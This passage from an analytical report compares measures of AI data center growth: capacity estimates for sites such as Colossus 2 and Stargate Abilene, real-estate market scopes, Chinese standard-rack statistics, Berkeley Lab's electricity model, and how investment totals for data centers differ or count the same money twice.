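| Campus | Epoch AI, IT capacity (MW) | Cleanview, operating capacity (MW) | Cleanview ÷ Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,836 | 1.47 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,032 | 1.00 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 900 | 1.09 |

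Cleanview's and Epoch's figures differ partly because they define capacity differently. Cleanview's "power capacity" is the electricity a campus is built to draw from the grid, including power for cooling, so it is closer to facility capacity than to IT capacity. Epoch says cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%, so Cleanview's figures should be about 1.2 to 1.5 times Epoch's if the definitions were the only difference. Only Colossus 2's ratio falls in that range.

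No single multiplier fits all three campuses. Multiplying Epoch's figures by 1.2 gives 1,495 MW for Colossus 2, which is 19% below Cleanview's figure, and 1,244 MW for New Carlisle, which is 21% above it. A multiplier of 1.4 brings Colossus 2 within 5% but overshoots Abilene by 28% and New Carlisle by 41%. Epoch uses 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for companies like SpaceX, but this doesn't resolve the mismatch at New Carlisle, because any peak PUE above 1 widens it. A facility's computers cannot draw more power than the whole facility, so Epoch's 1,037 MW and Cleanview's 1,032 MW cannot both be right for the same buildings on the same day.

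The date of an estimate matters most for Colossus 2, which has grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its IT capacity at 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Epoch's ranking of November 6 still listed 946 MW, which put the site behind New Carlisle. Within weeks Epoch had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 first. The extra 300 MW may have come online earlier, since Epoch changes a figure when it reviews the evidence. Cleanview's figure has also changed, and an undated, apparently older page that still names xAI as the developer gives 1,563 MW.

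Epoch's early November figure and Cleanview's December figure give a ratio of 1.94. Epoch's late November figure and the one on Cleanview's older page give 1.25, which looks like an ordinary peak PUE. The two sources can therefore appear to agree or to differ by nearly a factor of two, depending on when someone looked them up.

Epoch and Cleanview may disagree about how many buildings are running at Abilene. Epoch estimates 147 MW of facility capacity per building. At that rate, Cleanview's 900 MW would correspond to about six buildings, and Epoch's 824 MW of IT capacity, at a peak PUE of 1.4, would correspond to nearly eight.

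Estimation error could explain the rest. Epoch estimates the power of many sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and says 80% of its IT estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. If the true IT capacity were 860 MW, a peak PUE of 1.2 would give exactly Cleanview's 1,032 MW. Cleanview's figures can also be wrong, because they come from permits and utility filings, and companies sometimes build something different from what they filed.

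Power estimates can differ even for a well-documented site. Epoch found six sources for the power of each Abilene building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, estimates of IT capacity were about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the gas turbines. Epoch settled on 946 MW after reading SpaceX's stock market filing, which gave figures for "compute power" that add up to at least 830 MW. Epoch took that phrase to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and added 14% for the other IT equipment. If Epoch had taken it to mean all IT equipment, the estimate would have been 830 MW.

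Company announcements can also cover a different set of buildings. In December 2025 Elon Musk said a new purchase would bring xAI's computing capacity in the Memphis area to almost 2 GW. This is close to Cleanview's figure for Colossus 2, but Musk's total also included the original Colossus and a third building near Southaven, Mississippi, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI's 'Colossus' data center* (2025).

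A gap of less than about 40% between two sources' figures for one site therefore isn't good evidence that either is wrong, and a ranking of sites can change without any construction. Totals may be more reliable, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. For the three campuses together, Cleanview has 3,768 MW and Epoch 3,107 MW. The ratio of 1.21 is an ordinary peak PUE, though with only three sites this may be luck. Cleanview also records IT capacity for every building, which would allow a direct comparison with Epoch, but only paying customers can see those figures.

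### What property-market reports cover

Reports from real estate companies are among the most quoted sources for data center capacity in gigawatts, and many cover only space for rent. CBRE's total for the first half of 2026 is 10,903 MW of wholesale capacity, meaning space that landlords lease in large blocks. The total covers eight "primary" markets, which CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists as Northern Virginia, Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth, Phoenix, Chicago, Silicon Valley, Hillsboro in Oregon, and the New York area. (The press release mistakenly gives the total as "10.9 megawatts" instead of gigawatts.) CBRE reports smaller markets separately.

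This total leaves out the buildings that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own and occupy, companies' own server rooms, and everything outside the eight markets. The omission makes sense for CBRE's clients, since a tenant looking for 5 MW in Phoenix cannot rent part of a building that Google keeps for itself. But the total is a poor measure of the AI build-out because it excludes many of the largest sites, including Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene.

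JLL used to have a similar scope and then widened it, which shows how much the earlier count left out. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gave a colocation inventory of 15.5 GW in mid-2025. Six months later, Batson reported 39 GW, of which 19 GW was leased capacity and 20 GW was owned by hyperscalers. The second edition also added more than 40 markets. If the two totals were plotted on one chart, North American capacity would appear to have grown 2.5-fold in six months.

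Columbus, Ohio, shows how much of such a jump can come from the change of scope. JLL's figure for the city rose from 506 to 3,541 MW, moving it from tenth to third among North American markets. Of the new total, 2,622 MW is in buildings that hyperscalers own. The leased part rose by 413 MW, from 506 to 919, which matches JLL's statement that landlords opened more than 400 MW there in the second half of the year. New leased capacity therefore accounts for about 14% of the apparent growth. The rest comes from buildings that the earlier edition did not count, many of which had been running for years.

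The wider scope also changed what the vacancy rate measures. JLL reported 2.3% vacancy in mid-2025, or about 0.36 GW of empty space. The same empty space would be 0.9% of the wider 39 GW inventory. Batson cites the new rate of 1% as evidence against an AI bubble. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because occupants own half of the inventory, and that half counts as full however many servers are inside. CBRE's vacancy rate of 1.4%, which covers only leased space, better supports the claim that space is scarce.

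JLL has revised its history to match the new scope, so growth rates within one edition are more reliable than comparisons across editions. In its 2025 report, JLL put absorption (roughly, the capacity tenants newly took up, minus what they gave up) at 2.2 GW for the first half of that year. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reports 25 GW for the first half of 2026, double the level of a year earlier, which implies a revised figure of about 12.5 GW for the first half of 2025. Since developers completed only 9 GW in all of 2025, the new figures probably include commitments to unfinished buildings. CBRE reported absorption of 1.5 GW in its eight markets for the first half of 2026.

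The worldwide totals in JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) have a third scope, which includes on-premises (enterprise) data centers as well as leased and hyperscaler-owned capacity. The choice of scope affects growth rates as well as levels. In the Asia-Pacific region, JLL expects colocation capacity to grow 19% a year to 2030 and on-premises capacity to shrink by 6%, with the total growing 12%.

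### China's standard racks

Chinese official statistics count "standard racks". China had more than 13.73 million in operation at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report summarized in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT.

Despite its name, a standard rack is a unit of power. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation (2023) sets it at 2.5 kW in a local standard for green data centers. *数据中心白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), a data center white paper from the state research institute CAICT, uses the same conversion for national totals. By this rule, a common 4.5 kW cabinet counts as 1.8 standard racks and a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack as about 91. Shenzhen also defines an "ultra-large" data center as one with at least 10,000 standard racks, or 25 MW, which is a quarter of the power threshold that the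 Congressional Research Service cites for "hyperscale".

If the National Data Administration still uses 2.5 kW per rack, the national total of 13.73 million racks is about 34 GW. This is probably closest to IT capacity, since racks hold computing equipment and not cooling machinery. Treating the racks as physical cabinets and multiplying by 7.8 kW, Uptime's average without its densest sites, would give 107 GW, which is about three times too high.

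The 34 GW also includes empty racks. The Chinese government's action plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target of filling at least 60% of the country's racks by the end of 2025. The Beijing municipal government's glossary, *名词解释*, defines this utilization rate as racks in use divided by total racks. If China only just met the target, about 21 GW of its rack capacity held equipment, and average power draw was lower still.

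Converting the rack total to facility capacity would require a peak PUE, but Chinese PUE figures are normally annual averages, according to the Beijing glossary. Using the official 2025 average of 1.34 for ultra-large sites would therefore probably give too low a result, even for those sites. The 34 GW also isn't directly comparable with JLL's 39 GW for North America, which leaves out on-premises data centers. JLL's 1% vacancy rate is based on whether space is leased or owned, while the Chinese rate is based on whether racks are in use.

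## The case for measuring electricity used

Energy analysts mostly avoid the question of which buildings are data centers by starting from the equipment. A server uses electricity whether it sits in a law office's closet or on a gigawatt campus, so analysts can estimate a country's total from the number of servers and the power each one draws. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates US data center electricity use this way. Smith and colleagues, who wrote its latest report, describe the method of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, as broadly consistent with theirs.

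Estimating electricity use from equipment also avoids two problems with facility counts. Moving a hospital's servers into a colocation building changes the estimate only because the new building cools them more efficiently. Dropping small federal server rooms from an inventory doesn't change the estimate.

Electricity use measures the power data centers actually draw, for which their capacity in megawatts is only an upper limit. Utilities have to generate that electricity, and any estimate of carbon emissions starts from it.

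### How the Berkeley model works

The model begins with purchases, using IDC's data on shipments of servers (5.9 million in 2024) and AI accelerators (just over seven million). About 73% of the accelerators were GPUs, and the rest were custom chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use.

Smith and colleagues then assign the accelerators to servers, with two, four or eight GPUs in each GPU server and an average of six chips in each custom-chip server. They count an Nvidia NVL72 rack as 18 servers with four GPUs each, even though its 72 GPUs work as one machine. This choice doesn't affect the total power, because counting each rack as one server would give one-eighteenth as many servers, each using 18 times as much power.

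Shipments add to the installed base, the stock of servers in operation, and retirements reduce it:

installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − shipments from one service life ago

Servers with accelerators have a service life of five years. For conventional servers, it was 4.4 years until 2019 and rose to 5.7 years by 2023. The resulting installed base grew from 16.3 million servers in 2018, nearly all of them conventional, to 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.

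The next step is the average power of each server. Manufacturers publish a rated power, the most a server can draw, but servers spend much of their time idle. For an AI server, the formula is:

average power = (share of time working × working power) + (share of time idle × idle power)

Working power is the rated power times a scaling factor, and idle power is 20% of the rated power. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models run at 80% utilization. For inference, they use the utilization of ordinary enterprise servers, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hour and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. They assume this utilization rises from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. They use a similar formula for conventional servers, in which power rises from idle toward maximum as utilization increases.

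Separate estimates cover storage and network equipment outside the servers. Networks used 4.5% of all data center electricity in 2024, up from 3.4% in 2018. The model then multiplies the electricity used by all this equipment by the PUE of the type of facility that houses it.

The table shows the steps for an imaginary country, with invented round numbers as inputs. The country starts the year with 3,000 AI servers, buys 2,500 and retires 500, which leaves 5,000. It also has 100,000 conventional servers.

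| Step | Conventional | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Installed servers | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Maximum or working power | 500 W | 8 kW (80% of a 10 kW rating) |
| Idle power | 150 W | 2 kW |
| Utilization | 20% | 40% |
| Average power per server | 150 + 0.2 × 350 = 220 W | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 kW |
| All servers | 22 MW | 22 MW |
| Storage and networks | 8 MW | 3 MW |
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Whole facilities | 45 MW | 30 MW |

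The country's data centers draw 75 MW on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they use 657,000 MWh, or about 0.66 terawatt-hours (TWh). Excluding storage, networks and cooling, the 5,000 AI servers use as much electricity as the 100,000 conventional ones.

### The estimate for 2024

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, not counting cryptocurrency mines. This was 4.7% of the country's electricity and 14% more than in 2023, which implies about 168 TWh for that year. The average draw in 2024 was about 22 GW. At the national average PUE of 1.45, about 132 TWh reached the computing equipment, and the other 60 TWh went to cooling and electrical losses.

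The new figures for past years are slightly lower than those in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, and the 192 TWh is at the low end of that report's range for 2024. One reason is that IDC had cut its figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024. The other is that industry experts told Smith and colleagues that inference servers run well below the 40% utilization that the earlier report assumed. The researchers also counted custom AI chips, which the earlier report had left out. This raised the total, so the downward revisions must have been larger than the net decrease.

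The estimate fell because market data and expert opinion changed, not because anyone had metered data centers and found that they used less electricity than expected. It could change again in the next edition. The experts agreed that utilization was low, but Smith and colleagues still lack measurements that would confirm it.

### Where the type of facility comes back in

The model requires a rough breakdown of servers by type of building, but not a list of the buildings. If a group of servers draws 30 kW, the total including overhead such as cooling is 60 kW in a small server room with a PUE of 2, but about 33 kW in a Google data center at the company's average PUE of 1.09. Berkeley Lab's two very different estimates of the hyperscale share in 2014 suggest that the breakdown is uncertain.

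The effect on the national total is modest. Replacing the PUE of 1.45 with Uptime Institute's two averages, 1.52 and 1.36, would turn the 132 TWh that reached US computing equipment into totals of 201 and 180 TWh, both within about 6% of the published estimate. Mistakes about facility types therefore affect this total far less than they affect a count of facilities.

Utilization also differs by type of data center. In the 2024 report, it was about ten percentage points higher for conventional servers in colocation data centers than for those in enterprise data centers. For AI servers, idle power may matter more. Some experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers in AI data centers could draw up to 50% of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to answer users quickly. A hardware architect at a chipmaker confirmed the original figure of 20%, but could not say whether customers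 change the settings after installation. In the imaginary country, raising the idle power of AI servers from 20% to 50% of their rating would raise total electricity use by 14%.

Shipment data are also less reliable than they look, because analysts often derive them by estimating the revenue from accelerator sales and dividing it by a modeled average price. If sales were $10 billion, an average price of $25,000 would mean 400,000 chips, while a price of $30,000 would mean about 333,000. Custom chips are even harder to count, because their manufacturers usually report combined revenue for all customers and the companies that use the chips rarely publish numbers.

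IDC has only a worldwide figure for custom chips, so Smith and colleagues assume that all of them are in the United States. They know this is wrong, since Google rents out its custom chips in places such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, but they have no data on how many are abroad. A rough calculation suggests the error is small for 2024. The custom chips shipped that year would fill about 315,000 servers, around a fifth of all accelerated servers shipped. If custom chips were also in a fifth of installed accelerated servers, those servers would use about 8 TWh a year at the report's average of 950 watts each, including cooling. Even if half of them were abroad, the national total would be only about 2% too high.

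The timing of purchases could matter more. The published formula multiplies the installed base by all 8,760 hours of the year, so a server that arrives in December counts as if it had run since January. The imaginary country had 5,000 AI servers at the end of the year but only about 4,000 on average, and using the average would lower its total by 7%. Unless the full model corrects for this, it will tend to overstate electricity use when purchases are growing fast. Servers stored in a warehouse until a building or grid connection is ready would have the same effect.

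### Why published shares run from 2% to 6%

In November 2026, readers could find very different figures for data centers' share of US electricity. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026), reprinted from the environmental news site Grist, gave about 2%, and CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* (2026) gave 1.8%. Both reported the same study by Guidi and colleagues, which estimated that 403 hyperscale sites used 82 TWh. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* (2026), from an industry body called the International Data Center Authority, puts the share for all US data centers at 6%.

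The 1.8% and 2% figures differ because they use different national totals. Guidi and colleagues' percentages imply that the country used about 4,500 TWh, while Smith and colleagues' imply about 4,085 TWh, of which 82 TWh is 2.0%. To put all the estimates on a similar basis, the table uses Smith and colleagues' implied total for 2024 and the US Energy Information Administration's figures of 4,195 TWh for 2025 and 4,248 TWh for 2026, reported in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*.

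| Source | Period | What it covers | TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 hyperscale sites | 82 | 2.0% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All data centers except cryptocurrency mines | 192 | 4.7% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025, partly projected | The same | 234 | 5.6% |
| IDCA | 2026 | All data centers, including small rooms | 256 | 6.0% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026, projected | The same as for 2024 | 302 | 7.1% |

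Differences in scope explain most of the gap between 2% and 4.7%. Guidi and colleagues identified 675 hyperscale sites but lacked the data they needed for 272 of them. They infer from the IEA's figures that all US hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024, out of roughly 200 TWh for all data centers. Their 82 TWh estimate therefore probably misses about 38 TWh at other hyperscale sites. Adding the roughly 72 TWh used in colocation, enterprise and smaller data centers would bring the total to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh.

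Method adds uncertainty to this comparison, because Guidi and colleagues work from buildings rather than equipment. They multiply each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load. For 403 sites averaging 39.9 MW at 58% load, this gives:

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 million MWh

Changing the assumed load to 48% gives 68 TWh, and changing it to 70% gives 99 TWh. The 31 TWh range from this one assumption is nearly as large as the amount they probably miss at other hyperscale sites. Their method has the advantage of showing where the electricity is used, which a national model of equipment shipments cannot do by itself. They estimate, for instance, that hyperscale sites used 21 TWh in Virginia and 11 TWh in Oregon.

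The 4.7% and 6% figures differ mostly or entirely because they cover different years. IDCA puts US data center consumption at 29.2 GW, or 256 TWh a year if data centers draw that much constantly. This falls between Smith and colleagues' figures for 2025 and 2026, so the two sources roughly agree on consumption around the start of 2026.

IDCA instead attributes its higher estimates to small, inefficient server rooms that some other estimates leave out. That may explain the gap with some estimates, but not with Berkeley Lab's, whose shipment data include servers in rooms of every size. Small rooms also use too little electricity to explain a large gap. Guidi and colleagues, citing Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, note that internal data centers of all sizes used only about 10% of server electricity in 2023, down from more than 60% in 2014.

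IDCA's 6% figure for the US share is right only if 29.2 GW is the average draw. But IDCA calls its worldwide total in gigawatts a "footprint", which could mean capacity. If the 29.2 GW is capacity and sites draw 60% to 80% of it on average, as Epoch AI estimates for large AI sites, the US share would be between 3.6% and 4.8%.

Two other estimates support a share of around 5%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts data centers at 4% to 5% of US electricity "today", slightly below Smith and colleagues' 5.6% for 2025. It draws on state-level capacity data, which makes it a useful check on a model built from shipments. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, US demand rose by 2% in 2025 and data centers contributed about half of the increase. That is about 41 TWh, close to the 42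 TWh that Smith and colleagues project. This match is limited evidence, because the IEA's method resembles Berkeley Lab's and may share its errors.

Utilities' sales records could show how much electricity data centers use, but federal surveys do not list data centers as a separate type of customer. The available local figures don't match the estimates well. Fortune reports that the hyperscale sites in Guidi and colleagues' study used the equivalent of 15.5% of electricity sales in Virginia, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Missing sites probably explain some of the difference. But Dominion's figure also covers a later year, data centers of every type and only the company's own customers, so the gap doesn't show how much the study missed. In Oregon the figures are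 closer, at 18.6% for the study's sites and about 23% for all data centers in 2025.

### How much computing the electricity bought

Even a perfect electricity total would not show how much computing took place. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that better software and chips have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers worldwide rose 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold gain in efficiency would have let those data centers do about fifteen times as many tasks with 1.5 times the electricity.

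The mix of tasks has changed, because people increasingly use AI for video, long chains of reasoning and multi-step work by agents. These tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If 1% of tasks switched from simple replies to ones that need 1,000 times the energy, average energy per task would rise elevenfold and cancel the year's efficiency gain. The IEA reports that major AI companies' active users tripled over the past year and their revenue grew fivefold, but it has no comprehensive statistics on how intensively people use AI. The 50% rise in electricity use is therefore compatible with very different amounts of growth in AI use.

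IDCA estimates that up to 13% of US data center electricity does no useful computing because it runs cloud services that customers have stopped using but nobody has switched off. But growth in total electricity use slightly understates growth in the electricity used for computing, because cooling has improved. As the average US PUE fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, each terawatt-hour that entered a data center delivered about 7% more energy to the computers.

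## The case for counting money, and what investment totals include

Electricity use measures only the data centers that are already running. Companies start paying for a site much earlier, when they buy land, order transformers and reserve chips, so investors watch spending for an early sign of future capacity. A total in dollars can also combine purchases that are otherwise hard to add together, such as a building, a cooling tower and a rack of GPUs.

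Economists like dollar totals because they can compare them with the rest of the economy. *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh's 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, puts US investment in AI data centers, their equipment and their power infrastructure at $10.3 trillion for the eight years from 2025 through 2032. That would be 3.63% of GDP in an average year. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put railroad investment between 1865 and 1890 at about 2.4% of GDP.

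Another advantage of spending figures is that public companies have to publish them, and auditors examine the companies' annual accounts. Most other data about data centers, such as a developer's statement that a campus will reach 5 GW, lack this check.

But even an audited figure is useful only if readers know what it includes. The "cost" of a data center can mean the land and building, the power and cooling equipment, the servers, several years of rent, or some combination.

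### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates the cost of each site it tracks by multiplying the site's IT capacity by $38 billion per gigawatt. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion pays for the facility, land and utility works. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity could therefore appear in the news with any of these prices:

| What the figure describes | Billions of dollars | Calculation |
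|---|---|---|
| Facility, land and utility works | 12 | Given |
| Servers and networks | 26 | Given |
| The whole site | 38 | 12 + 26 |
| Each gigawatt of facility capacity | 27 to 32 | 38 ÷ a peak PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 |
| Five years' rent for the computing | 50 to almost 100 | 5 × 10 to almost 20 |

The annual rent for a gigawatt of computing is easy to confuse with the cost of building it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the rent at $40 billion a year, close to Epoch's $38 billion for building. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Huang's figure with builders' disclosures and found that it matches contracts of three to six months. Under contracts of five years or longer, the rent is $10 billion to almost $20 billion a year.

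Very low estimates probably leave out the computers. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives $10 million to $20 million per megawatt for "AI-optimized" sites, or $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. That range includes Epoch's $12 billion for construction but is far below its $38 billion for a whole site.

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt of facility capacity is slightly higher than Epoch's estimate, which is per gigawatt of IT capacity. The paper's example is a 200 MW campus that costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for IT equipment. At the paper's PUE of 1.2, the campus has about 167 MW of IT capacity, so it costs $49 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, 29% more than Epoch's figure.

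Most of that gap comes from the price of hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws 142 kW and costs about $4 million. At that price, the racks alone cost $28 billion per gigawatt, which is more than Epoch's $26 billion for all servers and networks.

The choice of chip has a fairly small effect on the cost per gigawatt. The brokerage Bernstein estimated in October that a 1 GW data center costs from $34.6 billion with OpenAI's Jalapeno chip to $39.5 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Prices of individual chips and servers vary much more, but the differences shrink when systems that use the same amount of power are compared. If Bernstein is measuring IT capacity, Epoch's estimate falls inside this range. If it is measuring facility capacity, the whole range lies between Epoch's $30 billion and Van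 Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion.

Power plants can add to the cost. Companies in the supply chain told the trade newspaper DigiTimes that most cost models ignore the expense of generating and transmitting electricity (Huang, 2026, *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom*). In Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the $0.4 billion for power covers items such as substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections. A campus that builds its own gas plant would have to spend more.

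Investment totals calculated from a cost per gigawatt include any error in the power estimate, so they are not independent evidence of growth. Epoch uses the same cost, $38 billion per gigawatt, for every site, whatever its chips or opening date. That puts Amazon's 1,037 MW New Carlisle campus at $39 billion. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the cost could be anywhere from $28 billion to $55 billion, even if the cost per gigawatt is exactly right.

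The $10.3 trillion total depends on a capacity forecast in the same way. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW of possible new capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt and got $8.2 trillion. The September version uses a forecast of only 183 GW by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at the same rate. Its total is still a quarter higher than March's because it also counts money spent by 2032 on projects that developers will finish later.

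### Construction spending, company spending and pledges

Three widely quoted investment totals differ by up to a factor of seven. The first is the US Census Bureau's latest estimate of data center construction, reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). The second, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), is the sum of the capital expenditure forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gave investors in October. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The third is the $500 billion Stargate program, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025.

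| Measure | Latest figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau construction spending | $105.2 billion | October 2026, as an annual rate | Private US data centers, without land, racks or servers |
| Capital expenditure of four companies | $720–740 billion | Forecast for 2026 | Long-lived assets worldwide, including some unrelated to AI |
| Stargate pledge | $500 billion | Four years | Planned US data centers for OpenAI |

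The Census figure is an annual rate. The Bureau adjusts one month's spending for the season and multiplies it by twelve. Spending in October itself was about $8.8 billion. According to NAIOP, a commercial real estate group, the Bureau used to include data centers in private office construction and began posting separate figures in July 2024, after years of requests from a contractors' association.

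The definitions in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending* include electrical work, air conditioning, emergency backup power, architects' fees and the contractor's profit, but exclude land, racks and servers. They are broader than Axios (2026) suggested when it described the series as covering only the warehouse-like "shells" of data centers. Power plants and electrical substations have their own category, so some of a large campus's spending on power may appear there.

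The series also includes all private data centers, whether or not they run AI. It doesn't clearly separate them from other offices, because the Bureau lists "computer centers" under general offices and separately defines data centers as buildings with hardware for storing, processing and transmitting digital information. A company's computer building could reasonably fit either category.

Dividing the Census figure, which leaves out servers, by construction's share of the total cost gives an estimate of total investment, but the result depends heavily on the share used. Axios cites estimates of about 20%, which would turn $105.2 billion into $526 billion a year. In Epoch's and Van Nieuwerburgh's models the share is about 32%, which gives roughly $330 billion. Even with the right share, the result would be rough, because companies install most of the servers after the construction work.

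Company spending is much larger, partly because it includes servers. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet told investors 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment and 35% to data centers. This is close to the 68% and 32% in Epoch's model.

Alphabet's accounts also show how poorly the company and Census figures match. The company spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. If 35% of that went to data centers, Alphabet alone was spending up to $72 billion a year on them, about three-quarters of the Census rate for all private owners in September. But Alphabet also builds in other countries, and its spending can include land and equipment not yet installed. The Census series excludes land and counts equipment once it is installed.

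Totals for company spending also depend on which companies they include. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a 2026 total of $828 billion for five companies, which is the top of Fitzgerald's range plus up to $88 billion from SpaceX. Van Nieuwerburgh also gives more than $800 billion for five companies, but includes Oracle instead of SpaceX.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but it also builds rockets and satellites. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion, or 65%, went to its cloud division, AWS. (Fitzgerald's text gives the share as 73%, which doesn't match those two figures.) Much of the other $27.6 billion presumably went to Amazon's retail business, which needs warehouses and delivery vehicles.

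Cloud divisions also buy equipment for ordinary computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* attributes roughly 75% of spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to AI. That share of Fitzgerald's total would be $540 billion to $555 billion. Companies don't report the split, and the same building or network can serve both kinds of computing, so the 75% is an informed guess.

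Stargate's $500 billion is a plan, and the money will be spent only if the projects get built. How much capacity it would buy is also uncertain. $500 billion would pay for about 13 GW of IT capacity at Epoch's cost per gigawatt, or about 10 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's. If it covered only construction and other companies paid for the servers, it would pay for more than 40 GW by Epoch's model.

Purchase commitments are firmer than pledges because they are signed contracts, but the money has not yet been spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had contracts for $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchases equal eighteen quarters of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate, but the contracts run for several years and include energy and inventory, some of it probably for the AI systems that Alphabet sells to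 other companies.

### How the same money gets counted twice

At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle buys Nvidia chips and rents the computing to OpenAI. The full terms are private, but at the $26 billion per gigawatt in Epoch's model, the campus's 824 MW of IT capacity needs about $21 billion of computing equipment. Oracle records that spending as capital expenditure, and Nvidia records the part that pays for its chips as revenue. OpenAI then pays for the equipment over several years through its rent, which also has to cover the building, the electricity and Oracle's profit.

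Adding Nvidia's revenue, Oracle's capital expenditure and OpenAI's computing bill would count most of the $21 billion three times. Stargate's $500 billion pledge also covers Abilene, so including it would count that money a fourth time. Nvidia also invests in OpenAI, and that investment can pass to Oracle as rent and return to Nvidia as payment for more chips. A list of AI investments would include both the funding and the chips it bought.

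This kind of chain is common. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, OpenAI and Anthropic lack the public credit ratings they would need to finance large sites themselves, so they rent from cloud companies that have such ratings. Counting only what equipment owners spend avoids double counting, because each server has one owner at a time.

Whether a pledge overlaps with company spending depends on which companies the spending total includes. Neuron Makers' *From Wafers to Gigawatts* presents Stargate's $500 billion as additional to spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. This is right for Abilene, because Oracle isn't one of the four. But adding Stargate to Van Nieuwerburgh's total, which includes Oracle, would count the Abilene servers twice.

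Financing a building can produce a similar overlap. Meta's Hyperion campus has about 2 GW of capacity and represents about $30 billion of investment, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Meta originally owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it. 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the joint venture's financing vehicle borrowed $27 billion and that Meta will rent the campus under five consecutive four-year leases. The debt pays for most of the construction, and Meta's rent repays the debt. A total that included the project's cost, its debt and its leases would therefore count much of the money three times.

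Hyperion's $30 billion probably doesn't include computers. It comes to $15 billion per gigawatt, slightly above Epoch's and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for construction and far below their estimates for a whole site. By Epoch's model, servers and networks for 2 GW of IT capacity would cost another $52 billion.

Adding one year's purchase commitments to the next year's capital expenditure can count the same equipment twice. Alphabet, for example, includes the price of servers in its purchase commitments when it signs the contract, and in its capital expenditure when the servers arrive.

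### Trends, prices and leases

A spending series that covers the same companies and purchases each time can still show whether investment is speeding up, just as a facility count with a fixed rule can. Census construction spending rose 94% in the year to October, and the combined spending of Fitzgerald's four companies rose 84% in the year to the third quarter. The two series cover mostly different purchases, since the Census leaves out the servers that account for much of the companies' spending. Their similar growth is therefore good evidence that investment has nearly doubled in a year.

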